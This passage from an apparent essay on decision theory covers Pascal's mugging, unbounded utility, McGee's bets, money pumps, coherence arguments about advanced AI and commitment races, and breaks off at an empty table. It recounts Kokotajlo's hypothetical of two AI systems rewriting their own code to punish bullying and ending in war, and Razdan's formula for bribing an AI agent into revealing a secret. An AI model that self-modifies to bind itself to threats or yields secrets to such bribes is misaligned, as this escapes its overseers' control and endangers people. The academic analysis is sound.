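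*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* argues that the probability that the mugger delivers would level off as the promised reward grows. If he really has magic powers, the same magic could produce any amount of happiness, so the probability never falls below the chance that he has those powers and keeps his promises. A commenter objected that a mugger who would probably keep a promise to do a card trick might be far less likely to keep a promise to provide quadrillions of years of life. On the commenter's view, Pascal's one in 10 quadrillion was an average over all possible promises, and he should have revised it when he heard how many years the mugger was offering.

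The commenter is right that Pascal should update, because a liar has good reason to name a huge number, which makes a huge number evidence of lying. But Baumann's reply works only if this evidence keeps getting stronger in proportion to the number. A being that could create 10³⁰ happy days would have to be a million times less likely to create 10³⁶ than 10³⁰, and there is no obvious reason why it should be.

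An agent could start with probabilities that fall fast enough to offset the growing stakes. But it might then never accept that the stakes are large, even when they are. Yudkowsky considers penalising hypotheses that would require a lot of computation, and points out that an agent reasoning this way might conclude that the galaxies are tiny lights painted on a backdrop, because that would take less computation than real galaxies.

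### When expected utility has no value

An ideal reasoner can face this difficulty without meeting a mugger. Peter de Blanc showed in 2007 that an agent's expected utilities can fail to converge if its utility function is unbounded and it assigns some probability to every computable hypothesis, as Solomonoff induction does.

A comment on *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* outlines a short program that picks a target level of utility at random, with the probabilities of a St. Petersburg game, and then searches through possible outcomes until it finds one at least that good. This works if a program can calculate the utility of each outcome. Because the program is short, the agent must give some probability p to the hypothesis that the world works this way. That hypothesis alone adds p × (1 + 1 + 1 + …) to an action's expected utility, an infinite amount however small p is. If utility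 is also unbounded below, a similar program adds an infinite loss, and the action's expected utility is undefined.

An agent in this position can't rank paying the mugger against refusing him, so it has no reason to choose either. Paul Christiano, an AI-alignment researcher, concludes in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* that accepting unbounded utilities probably requires us to stop using probability to represent uncertainty, or at least to make decisions.

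The mugger can therefore profit more reliably from a limited agent than from an ideal one. His claim draws attention to one far-fetched hypothesis. An agent that adds this hypothesis to a short list of ordinary possibilities and then calculates expected utility will conclude that it should pay. A more thorough agent would also consider countless other unlikely hypotheses, such as that the mugger is an evil tempter who punishes those who pay. It would avoid the mugger's trap, but it would be unable to decide anything by expected utility.

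### McGee's bets

In *An airtight Dutch book* (1999), Vann McGee argues that unbounded utility leaves an agent open to a sure loss. Neel Krishnaswami, in a comment on Yudkowsky's blog, summarised the assumptions as an agent that has unbounded utility and thinks infinitely many states of the world are possible. The argument also requires the agent to accept every bet with positive expected value.

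*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) presents the bets as a story in which Bill Gates meets a man named Ivan, who will toss a fair coin until it lands tails. The table gives Bill's winnings and losses in units of utility. An empty cell means the bet is void.

| | Tails first on toss 1 | On toss 2 | On toss 3 | On toss 4 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
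| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 0 |
| Bet 1 | +3 | | | | −1 |
| Bet 2 | −4 | +9 | | | |
| Bet 3 | | −10 | +21 | | |
| Bet 4 | | | −22 | +45 | |
| Bet 5 | | | | −46 | |
| All bets together | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Bet 5 also pays 93 if tails first comes up on toss 5, and the series continues for ever. Each loss is twice the previous loss plus 2, and each gain is twice the previous gain plus 3.

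Bet 1 has an expected value of 3/2. Bet 2 has an expected value of 9/4 − 4/2 = 1/4, bet 3 has 21/8 − 10/4 = 1/8, and in general bet n, for n of 2 or more, is worth 1/2ⁿ. All of these are positive, so Bill accepts every bet. But if tails first comes up on toss n, his gain on bet n is one dollar less than his loss on bet n + 1, and every other bet is void. Bill therefore loses a dollar whichever toss that is, and Ivan can ask for it without tossing the coin.

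The loss is certain only if the series never ends. If Ivan stops after 20 bets, Bill will almost certainly lose one unit, but he has about a one-in-a-million chance of winning more than 3 million. Bill's expected gain is almost 2 units, so the deal is bad for Ivan. Each new bet cancels the previous bet's big prize and replaces it with one that is twice as large and half as likely, so after infinitely many bets no prize is left.

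A limit on utility stops the series. If Bill can't gain more than 1,000 units, he accepts the first eight bets, the last of which offers a gain of 765. Without the limit, bet 9 would offer a gain of 1,533 with probability 1/512. With it, the expected gain is at most 1,000/512, or about 1.95. Bill declines because a loss of 766 with probability 1/256 gives a larger expected loss of 2.99.

*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* quotes McGee defending the use of an infinite series on the grounds that it would be surprising if rationality depended on our having only finitely many choices. This makes his result a claim about an ideal standard of rationality rather than a description of how to take money from anyone.

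Arntzenius and colleagues dispute even that claim, using a story in which Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may eat as many pieces as she likes, but will be expelled from Eden if she takes infinitely many. Whatever else she takes, she is better off with any one piece than without it, yet taking them all gets her expelled. If Eve decides about all the pieces at once, she should choose some large finite number. Bill should likewise accept a finite number of Ivan's bets. There is no best number, but accepting any finite number is better than accepting none, which is still better than accepting them all.

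If the choices come one at a time and Eve can't influence her later choices, she will take every piece and be expelled. Arntzenius and colleagues accept this, and conclude that she is expelled because she can't bind herself, not because she is irrational. Committing to stop at the millionth piece would have prevented her expulsion without requiring her utility to be bounded.

They also give a version in which each victim has bounded utility. They split each bet among many people so that each risks losing $1 for the chance to win a little more than $2. If each person's utility is proportional to money over such small sums, every bet is favourable to the person taking it, yet the group is certain to lose $1. The group has infinitely many members with unlimited money between them, so the example still involves something unbounded.

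In *Trust in Bayes*, Yudkowsky adds that a limit on utility doesn't remove every such puzzle. Suppose an agent can never have more than $1 of utility. Someone offers it 50 cents today, 75 cents if it waits until tomorrow, 87.5 cents if it waits until the day after, and so on. Waiting is better at each step, so the agent never collects anything. Krishnaswami replied that McGee's requirement is still useful because, if utility is bounded, the expected value of all the bets together in McGee's construction equals the sum of their separate expected values, so an agent can safely judge each bet by itself.

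McGee's version of the series also requires the agent to calculate precisely. A bettor who ignored profits below a hundredth of a unit would stop after six bets. But *Trust in Bayes* gives another series in which every bet has an expected value of 1 unit. Someone who took them all would lose a unit half the time and break even otherwise, so an agent that makes small arithmetic errors could still be exploited.

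### Trading a prize for a fresh ticket

A simpler exchange doesn't need infinitely many bets. Suppose an agent with unbounded utility has a ticket for a St. Petersburg game whose prizes are in units of utility, and the ticket wins 8 units. A dealer offers a fresh ticket in return for the prize and one more unit. The fresh ticket has infinite expected value, so the agent accepts, as it would have done whatever the prize was. It now has the same kind of ticket it began with, but one unit less. The dealer can repeat this as long as he likes.

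With a ceiling of 1,024 units, as in the earlier example, the fresh ticket is worth only 11. If offered one such exchange, the agent would trade a prize of 2, 4 or 8, because the ticket is worth more, but would keep a prize of 16 or more.

The agent's loss in this exchange isn't certain, because the new ticket might win more than the old one. Arntzenius and colleagues describe a pair of lottery tickets, A and B, that make the loss certain. Ticket A pays $1, $2, $4 and so on, with probabilities that fall slowly enough to make its expected value infinite. If A is worth $1, B is worth $2. Otherwise, B is worth double A with probability 3/7 and half of A with probability 4/7. Whatever A is worth, B is worth more on average, so Bill pays a cent to exchange A for B. But the same probabilities hold in the other direction, so A is also worth more on average whatever B is worth, and Bill pays another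 cent to get A back.

He has lost two cents after two trades. This requires a lottery that can pay prizes of any size, and no real lottery can. An agent that committed to keeping its first ticket would also avoid the loss.

### How much a bound protects

*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* claims that bounded utility stops Pascal's mugging, but whether it does depends on the size of the bound. Suppose a stranger demands 5 units, and the worst possible outcome would lower the victim's utility by B units. However many deaths the stranger threatens, the threatened harm H can't be greater than B, so the critical probability can't be lower than 5/B.

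| Largest possible loss (B) | Lowest critical probability | Could a mugger succeed at odds of one in a million? | At one in 10 quadrillion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 200 | No | No |
| 1 million | 5 in a million | No | No |
| 1 billion | 5 in a billion | Yes | No |
| 1 quintillion (10¹⁸) | 5 in a quintillion | Yes | Yes |

With a bound of one million, the agent can ignore any stranger whose threat it considers less likely than 5 in a million. Raising the bound to a quintillion leaves it vulnerable to a mugger as implausible as Bostrom's. When the threatened harm is below the bound, an agent with bounded utility makes the same calculation as one with unbounded utility. Protection against threats also requires a floor on how bad things can be, since a ceiling on how good they can be protects only against extravagant promises.

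Utilities have no natural scale, so how easily an agent can be exploited depends on how bad its worst outcome is relative to the demand. Suppose an agent believes that $5 could do as much good as saving a thousandth of a life, and its worst outcome is the death of all eight billion people. Its lowest critical probability for a $5 demand is then one in 8 trillion. To be safe from any stranger whose threat it gives a one-in-a-million probability of being true, it would need a floor at 1,000 deaths, which would make it indifferent between 1,000 deaths and eight billion.

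A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* made the same objection, that a bound low enough to matter in practice looks like insensitivity to how many people are affected, while a very high one is effectively no bound at all. The author replied that the bound they had in mind was very high and that the post wasn't meant to be practical.

Bounds on utility also lead to odd choices when nobody is making threats. Yudkowsky points out that an agent near its upper bound would prefer a 50% chance of a decillion units of fun to a 49.99% chance of 3↑↑↑3 units. Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022) shows that, if the value of an outcome is the sum of its value for each person, bounded theories sometimes recommend prospects that are better for no one and worse for some people.

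Beckstead and Thomas (2020) prove in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that every theory of how to value gambles has at least one of three faults. It may be reckless, risking arbitrarily great gains at arbitrarily long odds for an enormous prize, as theories with unbounded utility do. It may be timid, giving up arbitrarily great gains to avoid a tiny increase in risk, as theories with bounded utility do. A theory that is neither must sometimes rank gamble A above gamble B and B above C without ranking A above C.

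### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Another defence is to treat very small probabilities as zero without changing the utility function. In 1714, Nicolas Bernoulli suggested this for his own St. Petersburg game.

Adam Chalmers (2017), in *An offer you can't (rationally) refuse*, an honours thesis at the University of Sydney, argues that an expected-value maximiser without this defence could lose much more than its wallet. Someone who offers it "malicious gambles" can reorder its preferences. Vipul Razdan, in *Bounding the Long Tail*, gives a formula for this kind of manipulation. Suppose that an action would lead to an outcome with utility U(O), which is negative, and that an exploiter promises a reward worth U(R) for doing it. If the agent believes the promise with probability p, the expected utility of the action is

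p × U(R) + U(O).

If the agent would lose 1,000 units by revealing a secret and p is one in a trillion, a promised reward of more than a quadrillion units is enough to make it reveal the secret, and the exploiter never has to deliver the reward.

Chalmers and Razdan both favour a rule called rationally negligible probabilities, from the philosopher Nick Smith. As Razdan describes it, the agent ignores outcomes whose probability is below a threshold ε, which can vary with the situation but must not exceed the probability of the most likely outcome. Without this limit, an agent with a threshold of one in 1,000 would ignore every possible result of a lottery with a million equally likely tickets.

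The threshold needs some justification. Razdan, who proposes the rule for AI agents, sets the threshold no lower than the probability that the agent's own reasoning has failed completely, which might be one in 10 billion for a well-designed system. If a hypothesis is less likely than that, any apparent evidence for it is more likely to come from a malfunction than from the hypothesis being true.

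Such a low threshold would stop Bostrom's mugger, whose chance of keeping his promise was one in 10 quadrillion, but it wouldn't protect the agent from threats with a probability above it. If the agent thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that a stranger's threat is real, the stranger can still extract 5 units by threatening a harm of more than 5 billion. A higher threshold would stop him too, but it would also make the agent ignore a larger number of genuine dangers. Razdan answers that most catastrophic risks are far more likely than one in 10 billion, which is a reason to keep the threshold low.

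The rule also depends on how the agent divides up the possibilities. In a lottery with 200 equally likely tickets, an agent that ignores probabilities below 1% would accept one cent for promising to pay $1,000 if ticket 1 wins, because the chance is only 0.5%. If it judges each bet separately, it would accept the same deal for every other ticket, collecting $2 in total and paying out $1,000 for certain. An agent that considered all its bets together would notice the danger after the first few. But a limited agent might judge risks one at a time and round small ones down to zero as a shortcut, which would protect it from Pascal's mugger but leave it open to this kind of exploitation.

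### How closely the mugging resembles a real conflict

A real threatener's means are usually known and limited, as Alice's were. When a stranger claims unlimited magic powers, the victim can't know what the stranger could do, so it has to rely on its starting assumptions instead of evidence. If we apply the earlier test by holding the victim's utilities constant beyond anything the stranger could really do, the threat no longer affects the victim's decision.

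The mugging is also usually told as a single meeting, but anyone can repeat the mugger's words. Suppose that Pascal has $10,000, pays $10 to every mugger he meets, and has a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of being rewarded each time. He would run out of money after 1,000 payments, with a one-in-a-trillion chance of ever being rewarded. A person would quickly learn to refuse, but an agent with unbounded utility might keep paying, because the cost of future muggings is finite and each mugger can name a reward large enough to outweigh it. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues Bostrom's story. In it, a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates of expected utility, and they discuss how far this would help him avoid future muggings.

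Even an agent that pursues enormous stakes at tiny odds would pay the mugger only if he persuaded it that paying him was the best long shot available. The agent might have a better chance of affecting a vast number of lives if it spent the five dollars on research or saved it for a more credible opportunity. It would then be neglecting ordinary concerns for a long shot, but nobody would be exploiting it.

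*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* removes the magic from the story. A mugger in a pub asks for a pint and appeals to plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action could affect it. He still offers the victim a tiny probability of something enormous, but he is harder to dismiss as a liar.

Threats of nuclear war come closer to a real conflict. Suppose that refusing a demand would raise the chance of a war that kills 100 million people by one in a million. The expected loss is 100 lives, so a government that minimised expected deaths would make any concession expected to cause fewer than 100 deaths. It would give in even if its utility had a lower bound set at the death of everyone on Earth.

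## Sure-loss trades and what it means to behave like a maximiser

McGee's bets exploit an agent because it maximises expected value without an upper limit. A better-known argument holds that agents are exploitable when they do *not* maximise expected utility, and that any sufficiently capable agent will therefore end up behaving like a maximiser.

### A money pump with prices

Gustafsson, who wrote the dialogue about Bentham and the mugger, opens *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) with a new professor in 1955 and a corrupt dean who has three contracts on his desk.

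| Contract | Post | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

The professor thinks one step up in rank is worth more than $500, so she prefers A to B and B to C. But C pays a lot more than A, so she prefers C to A. She starts with contract A. The dean charges her $20 each time to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A. She now has the contract she started with and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the swaps.

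Unbounded utility can't be the cause, because no utility function fits her preferences. It would have to assign A a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A. She also doesn't have to calculate exactly. If each swap is worth $100 to her, she can underestimate its value by a factor of four and still pay.

She can escape this version by thinking ahead. If she knows that the dean will make three offers, she can see that accepting B will lead her to pay for A again, leaving her with A and $60 less. She likes C better than that, so she pays $20 for C and stops there.

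Gustafsson describes another scheme that works even if she thinks ahead. The dean offers to leave her alone with contract A for $20. If she refuses, he will offer her a free swap of A for B, and if she refuses that, a free swap of A for C. She knows she would accept C at the last step, so the second step is really a choice between B and C, and she would take B. The first step is therefore a choice between B and keeping A for $20. She prefers keeping A, even for $20, so she pays for a contract she could have kept by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson extends the scheme until the victim pays more than $1,000,000.

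The professor loses money here because she foresees that she wouldn't refuse the dean's later offers. He hasn't threatened her, and she would welcome each offer when it came. A firm plan to refuse everything would save her the $20, but Gustafsson assumes that a rational choice depends only on what the agent can still reach, not on earlier plans or missed opportunities. This assumption is close to the indifference to the past that Kokotajlo attributes to forward-looking agents.

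### From sure losses to expected utility

Cyclic preferences are only one way to depart from expected-utility maximisation. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences among gambles fit an expected-utility function if and only if they meet four conditions:

- *Completeness*: for any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
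- *Transitivity*: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- *Independence*: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a given chance of A to the same chance of B, when the alternative to both is the same.
- *Continuity*: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse.

Many people violate independence. Gustafsson's example is someone who prefers a certain $1 million to an even chance of $3 million, but also prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. Suppose she holds a ticket that pays $1 million if a draw succeeds, and the draw has a two-in-three chance of success. A dealer offers to replace the $1 million prize with a coin toss for $3 million, for a dollar. She accepts, because the trade gives her a one-in-three chance of $3 million overall.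 If the draw succeeds, she faces only the coin toss, and she pays another dollar to have a certain $1 million instead. She ends up with what her original ticket would have paid, less one dollar if the draw fails or two if it succeeds.

The argument from exploitation combines such examples with the theorem. An agent that violates any of the four conditions is open to a sure loss. Advanced AI systems will be competent enough to avoid sure losses, so they will satisfy all four conditions and act as if they maximise expected utility, even if they contain no explicit utility function. Steve Omohundro put forward an early version in 2007, and Yudkowsky developed it later.

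### Where the argument fails

Adam Bales (2023) rejects both premises in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*. Against the first, he points out that nobody has found a money pump for continuity.

Suppose an agent prefers two chocolate bars to one, and one to sudden death, but won't accept any risk of death, however small, for the second bar. It would pay a penny to avoid a 10%, 1% or 0.001% risk of death. Bales calls this quasi-exploitation. The price stays fixed while the benefit shrinks towards nothing, but the agent still gets something for its penny, so its loss isn't certain.

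Pascal's mugger relies on a different weakness. Even if an agent's utility function is unbounded, an agent that assigns death a finite disutility stops paying the penny once the risk of death is small enough, so the mugger has to name a greater harm each time the probability falls. He could keep threatening the same harm against an agent that violates continuity.

Bales's second objection is that the drawbacks of complete protection from sure-loss trades may outweigh the benefits. An exploitable pattern of preferences does no harm unless someone knows about it, wants to exploit it and has the means. For example, someone who has none of a rare mineral can't exploit a cycle of preferences involving it.

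Company boards face fierce competition and still decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose one director ranks three plans X, Y, Z, another Y, Z, X, and a third Z, X, Y. Majorities then prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Boards presumably keep voting this way because the cycles rarely harm them much or because voting has other advantages.

Consistency also takes effort that could go into something more useful, such as understanding the stock market. Exact maximisation is computationally intractable for an agent that distinguishes enough possibilities, although the agent may be able to approximate it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) concludes that maximising expected utility isn't always a good use of limited resources. Bales adds that humans violate the conditions in various ways while many other animals come close to satisfying them, so greater intelligence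 might not bring greater consistency.

A weaker claim survives. The pressure to avoid exploitation may push AI systems towards approximating a maximiser, especially in situations they often meet and where someone is likely to exploit them.

### Agents that leave some options unranked

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, disputes the first premise on different grounds. He argues that no theorem shows that every agent that doesn't behave like a maximiser is liable to choose a strategy that is worse by its own standards. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not concern losses. Dutch book arguments do, but they restrict an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

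Thornley thinks an agent can safely drop the completeness condition. He imagines someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent between them, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg. If she still has no preference after the dollar is added, she has what he calls a preferential gap, and no expected-utility function fits her preferences.

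She is willing to swap the egg she owns for the album, and to swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. She would be exploited and lose a dollar if she made both trades, but she can refuse the second and keep the album without going against any of her preferences. Thornley proposes a policy that rules out the second trade, under which she never chooses an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. Because she gave up the egg, she won't accept the egg minus a dollar. The professor can't refuse as easily, because refusing the dean's last swap means keeping a contract she likes less.

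Gustafsson has a scheme for agents with gaps as well. Suppose a dealer makes the owner of the egg four offers in turn, and each is available only if she has refused the ones before:

1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album minus $1.

A cautious agent pays a dollar at the first offer, although she could have kept the egg for nothing by refusing all four. She reasons backwards from the fourth offer, where she might choose either way because a dollar isn't enough to make her prefer one option to the other. Reaching that offer could leave her with a worse version of the album, so it is safer to accept the third. At the second offer she therefore chooses between the album and the egg minus $2, and again might choose either. Refusing the first offer could thus cost her $2 and can't lead to anything she likes better than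 the egg minus $1.

Thornley's policy defeats this scheme too. An agent who follows it and has refused to pay $1 to keep the egg won't later pay $2 to keep it, so she has no reason to pay the first dollar as a precaution. Gustafsson would object that an option she has already turned down is a sunk cost and shouldn't affect her choice. But he is arguing about what rationality requires, while Thornley is asking whether advanced AI systems will in fact ignore their past choices. A system that remembers those choices can avoid the loss without acting against its preferences.

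A commenter pointed out a flaw in the original policy. If an agent turned down a safe option for a better gamble and lost, the policy would forbid it to accept a slightly worse version of the safe option, even though accepting would improve its position. Thornley agreed that the policy should apply only if the agent has learned nothing new about uncertain outcomes in the meantime.

### What defenders of the argument reply

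The commenter habryka objected that the theorems clearly are about coherence, despite Thornley's title. He also found completeness reasonable and asked for a concrete example of a powerful, useful system without it. The first objection is mostly about terminology, and the second does not count against Thornley's policy.

Other commenters argued that Thornley had moved the missing preferences into the agent's memory, since an agent that always acts consistently with its earlier choices will look more and more as though it had complete preferences. Thornley partly agreed. An agent that has chosen the egg over the album must afterwards act as if it preferred the egg to a worse version of the album, though it can still lack a preference between the egg and the album. After a wide enough variety of choices it would have to act as if its preferences were complete, but that might take a very long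 time or never happen.

*Why Not Subagents?* (2023), a post co-written by the AI-safety researcher John Wentworth, argues that unranked options make an agent miss sure gains even if they don't cause sure losses. In its example, John and David must agree on a pizza. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John likes anchovy least and David likes it best. They have a mushroom pizza. One person offers to swap it for anchovy, and another offers to swap anchovy for pepperoni. John vetoes the first swap, so they never get the pepperoni pizza they both prefer. They could do better by agreeing in advance to give up some of their vetoes, possibly at random. Wentworth had earlier seen nothing wrong with incomplete preferences, but now concluded that agents who have them will tend to make commitments that complete their preferences.

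Thornley replied in a comment on *Why Not Subagents* that this result depends on judging each swap in isolation. A pair that looked ahead would accept the anchovy to get the pepperoni. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* develops a general rule of this kind, under which the agent chooses among whole plans that are acceptable to it. Petersen derives conditions under which an agent that follows the rule neither accepts sure losses nor passes up sure gains. One critic, discussing the paper, thought the rule just makes the drift towards complete preferences happen at the outset.

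This dispute is partly about what counts as a preference. Bales himself suspects that the exploitation argument for completeness works if the aim is only to model an AI's behaviour. But none of the replies gives an example where an agent following the repaired policy would have to accept a sure loss. The policy requires the agent to remember what it turned down and to foresee the trades ahead, so an agent that forgets its earlier choices could still lose its dollar.

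### Two kinds of protection

Both claims about maximisers can be true because they concern different kinds of exploitation. An agent is safe from sure-loss trades if its choices are consistent enough that nobody can lead it through a series of trades that returns it to where it started, minus a loss. Its safety from threats depends on whether its choices give other people a reason to threaten it.

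Bob satisfies all four conditions, so the dean could not take any money from him with a finite series of swaps. But he pays Alice $1,000 when he thinks there is a 20% chance that she will press her button. This choice is consistent, and it makes threatening him profitable.

The professor could have the opposite combination. Suppose everyone knows that she refuses all demands backed by threats. The dean then gains nothing by threatening to cancel her appointment, and if he did cancel it, he would lose a professor he wants. But he can still collect $60 by offering her one contract after another.

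The victim of a money pump loses something they could have kept by walking away. Bob can't keep his $10,000 for certain by walking away from Alice, because her threat has removed that option. He loses $1,000 compared with never having met her, but inconsistent preferences didn't cause the loss, so removing inconsistencies won't help him. Bales makes a similar point about ordinary life, where people are exploited more often through threats, false information or economic power than through the structure of their preferences.

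### What "behaving like a maximiser" can mean

If maximisers are open to threats, it would be useful to know which agents behave like maximisers. But taken literally, "behaving like a maximiser" describes every agent. Bales imagines an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. Its preferences seem circular, but all three trades may be good ones, because it may value a banana at the second moment more than an apple at the first, a carrot at the third more than a banana at the second, and an apple at the fourth more than either.

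The same method works for any behaviour. If we assign a utility of 1 to doing exactly what the agent did and 0 to everything else, the agent has maximised its utility. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) also notes that expected utility can trivially describe any behaviour if it applies to whole histories of action. A utility function that only takes the values 0 and 1 is bounded, so even the victim of Pascal's mugging could count as a maximiser with bounded utility. Such descriptions can't help predict who will give in to a threat.

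The phrase "behaves like a maximiser" is informative only if someone decides in advance what the agent's preferences are about. Thornley describes an agent that pays to trade vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla. If the agent cares about flavours, it is wasting money and has a reason to change, but if it cares about the sequence of trades, it may be getting exactly what it wants. Gustafsson's restriction is to treat two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to care about the difference.

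Another approach is to fix the options and check whether an agent's choices satisfy the conditions. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) sets up such a test for language models, using the four conditions above. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) likewise treats its conditions as restrictions to test, since they don't follow automatically from how a model is built. The results can be misleading if the test forces a choice. According to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), a fully rational agent can look less than fully rational when it has to choose between options it can't compare. These tests also measure only consistency, so Bob would pass them all even though he would pay Alice.

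For threats, a narrower and more useful test is whether the agent's choice changes predictably when someone else changes its payoffs, regardless of the history. Suppose Bob keeps his $10,000 in cash in a building with faulty wiring, and a repair costs $1,000. If the chance of a fire that burns all the money rises from 5% to 20%, the repair becomes worth buying. Alice can create the same odds and price with her button. Three agents in Bob's position might respond as follows.

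| Agent | When the fire risk rises to 20% | When Alice raises the risk to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Follows payoffs whatever the history | Pays for the repair | Pays Alice |
| Follows payoffs except under threat | Pays for the repair | Refuses |
| Ignores payoffs | Does nothing | Refuses |

All three could be described as maximising some utility function, but Alice can profit only from the first. The test can be run without knowing that function, whether it is bounded, or how carefully the agent calculates, so it applies equally to an ideal reasoner and to an animal or program that acts from habit. The result can be a matter of degree, such as how much more often the agent pays as the risk rises. The test does not detect cyclic preferences, which need a separate test.

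The two situations must also have the same future consequences, because an agent that cares only about the future could refuse Alice to protect its reputation. Testing whether history itself matters to the agent therefore requires either a secret, unrepeatable threat or wiring that becomes more dangerous each time Bob pays for a repair.

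## Who commits first, and whether more thinking makes an agent easier to exploit

Alice can make her threat to press her button believable by committing to it. Suppose she connects the button to a device that presses it whenever Bob refuses. If Bob can see the device, he can't rely on her backing down, because she no longer has a decision to make after he refuses.

In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls that in graduate school he came up with the idea that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

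### Chicken

The standard example is Chicken, a game in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. In this version, Alice's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Bob swerves | Bob drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| Alice swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 5 |
| Alice drives straight | 5, −1 | −100, −100 |

Suppose Bob thinks that Alice will drive straight with probability q. Swerving gives him −q on average, and driving straight gives him 5(1 − q) − 100q, or 5 − 105q. He should therefore swerve if q is above 5/104, about 4.8%. If Bob sees Alice throw her steering wheel out of the window, q rises to 1. He then has a choice between −1 and −100, so he swerves and Alice gets 5.

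This doesn't require unbounded utility, since every payoff lies between −100 and 5. It doesn't require exact maximisation either. Bob would still swerve if he were 90% sure that Alice had a spare wheel and would use it. A driver who avoids oncoming cars out of habit would swerve too.

Bob could have thrown out his own wheel before Alice threw out hers, and then she would have had to swerve. A driver can use this move to attack or to defend, and either way benefits from making it first.

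### The race to commit

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo argues that forward-looking agents will hurry to commit for this reason. Who counts as first depends on what each agent has learned about the other by the time it chooses, not on clock time. If Bob throws out his wheel at eleven and Alice throws out hers at noon without having heard about it, his head start doesn't help him. An agent can also learn about a commitment by predicting it, so merely thinking about an opponent can put an agent in the position of the driver who sees the other's wheel fly out.

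The earlier an agent commits, the less it knows about the world and the agents it will meet. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to grab the larger share of a growing pot or let it grow. Both would do better if they waited, but each gains by grabbing before the other does. Similarly, all the agents would benefit from thinking longer before committing, but each has a reason to commit early.

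In Kokotajlo's example of how this could end, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then alter themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution allows, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its standard. Years later they meet and end up in all-out war.

The earlier example of dividing 100 units shows how small the disagreement could be. Nash's solution gave the player with linear utility 66.7, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gave it 61.8, leaving 38.2 for its opponent. If each player insists on the solution that favours it, they demand 66.7 and 38.2. These demands exceed the total by only 4.9, but if both players have committed to fight over any shortfall, they may lose everything.

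Some of Kokotajlo's readers thought that sensible agents would avoid this. One pointed out that commitments are a disadvantage for anyone who can't predict the future well, because they rule out options that might prove useful. Kokotajlo agreed that agents would weigh this disadvantage, but thought the race would still make them commit sooner than was best for everyone. Another reader suggested commitments with exceptions, such as "I will punish this demand unless I meet an agent of that kind". Kokotajlo answered that thinking of the right exceptions takes time, during which the agent might realise that some opponent will threaten it whatever it does. A cowardly agent would then make an exception for that opponent.

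He also considers the objection that brutal threats and costly fights are rare among people today. People find it hard to bind themselves, but an AI system might be able to do so by changing its own code. It might also be harder to retaliate against.

The race to commit first does not depend on unbounded utility, since the players were dividing only 100 units. It does require agents that accept few limits on their methods, because each must be willing to threaten others or disable itself whenever it expects to gain by doing so. Limited computing power also matters, because an ideal reasoner that had already worked out every consequence would never have to choose between committing now and thinking for longer.

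### When ability is a handicap

Suppose a simple program can only demand 9 units out of 10. An agent that can predict this knows that haggling is useless, so it accepts 1 unit. An agent that couldn't predict it might insist on half, leaving both with nothing. If no agent could predict the program, nobody would gain by building it. The more capable agent is easier to exploit because it foresees the program's fixed demand and adapts to it.

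*I'd Rather Stay Stupid* (Seeman, 2013) describes a related handicap. Two players receive the same large number, and each decides whether to factor it (find the smaller numbers that multiply to give it). Player 1's reward comes first in each cell.

| | Player 2 factors | Player 2 doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 factors | 1, 1 | 1, 3 |
| Player 1 doesn't | 3, 1 | −10, −10 |

This is a form of Chicken, where factoring is swerving. At first player 1 has an ordinary computer that can't factor such a number, while player 2 has a quantum computer that can do it without a penalty for the computation. Player 2 knows that player 1 won't factor, so she gets 1 if she factors and −10 if she doesn't. She factors, and player 1 gets 3.

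Now someone offers player 1 a free quantum computer. It would leave him at least as well off for every combination of choices. But it creates two new equilibria, meaning pairs of strategies that neither player would gain by changing alone. In one, player 1 factors and player 2 doesn't, and in the other, each factors with probability 11/13. Player 1's average payoff is only 1 in both. The old equilibrium still exists, so he might keep his 3, but that payoff is no longer guaranteed. Seeman judges each situation by its worst equilibrium and concludes that player 1 should refuse the computer.

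Seeman treats factoring on the ordinary computer as an infinite loss, but a finite loss would be enough for the example. If factoring reduced player 1's payoff by just 12 units, he would end up with −11, which is still worse than the −10 he would get if neither player factored.

In another of Seeman's examples the loss is certain. The table again gives player 1's payoff first.

| | Player 2 chooses a | Player 2 chooses b |
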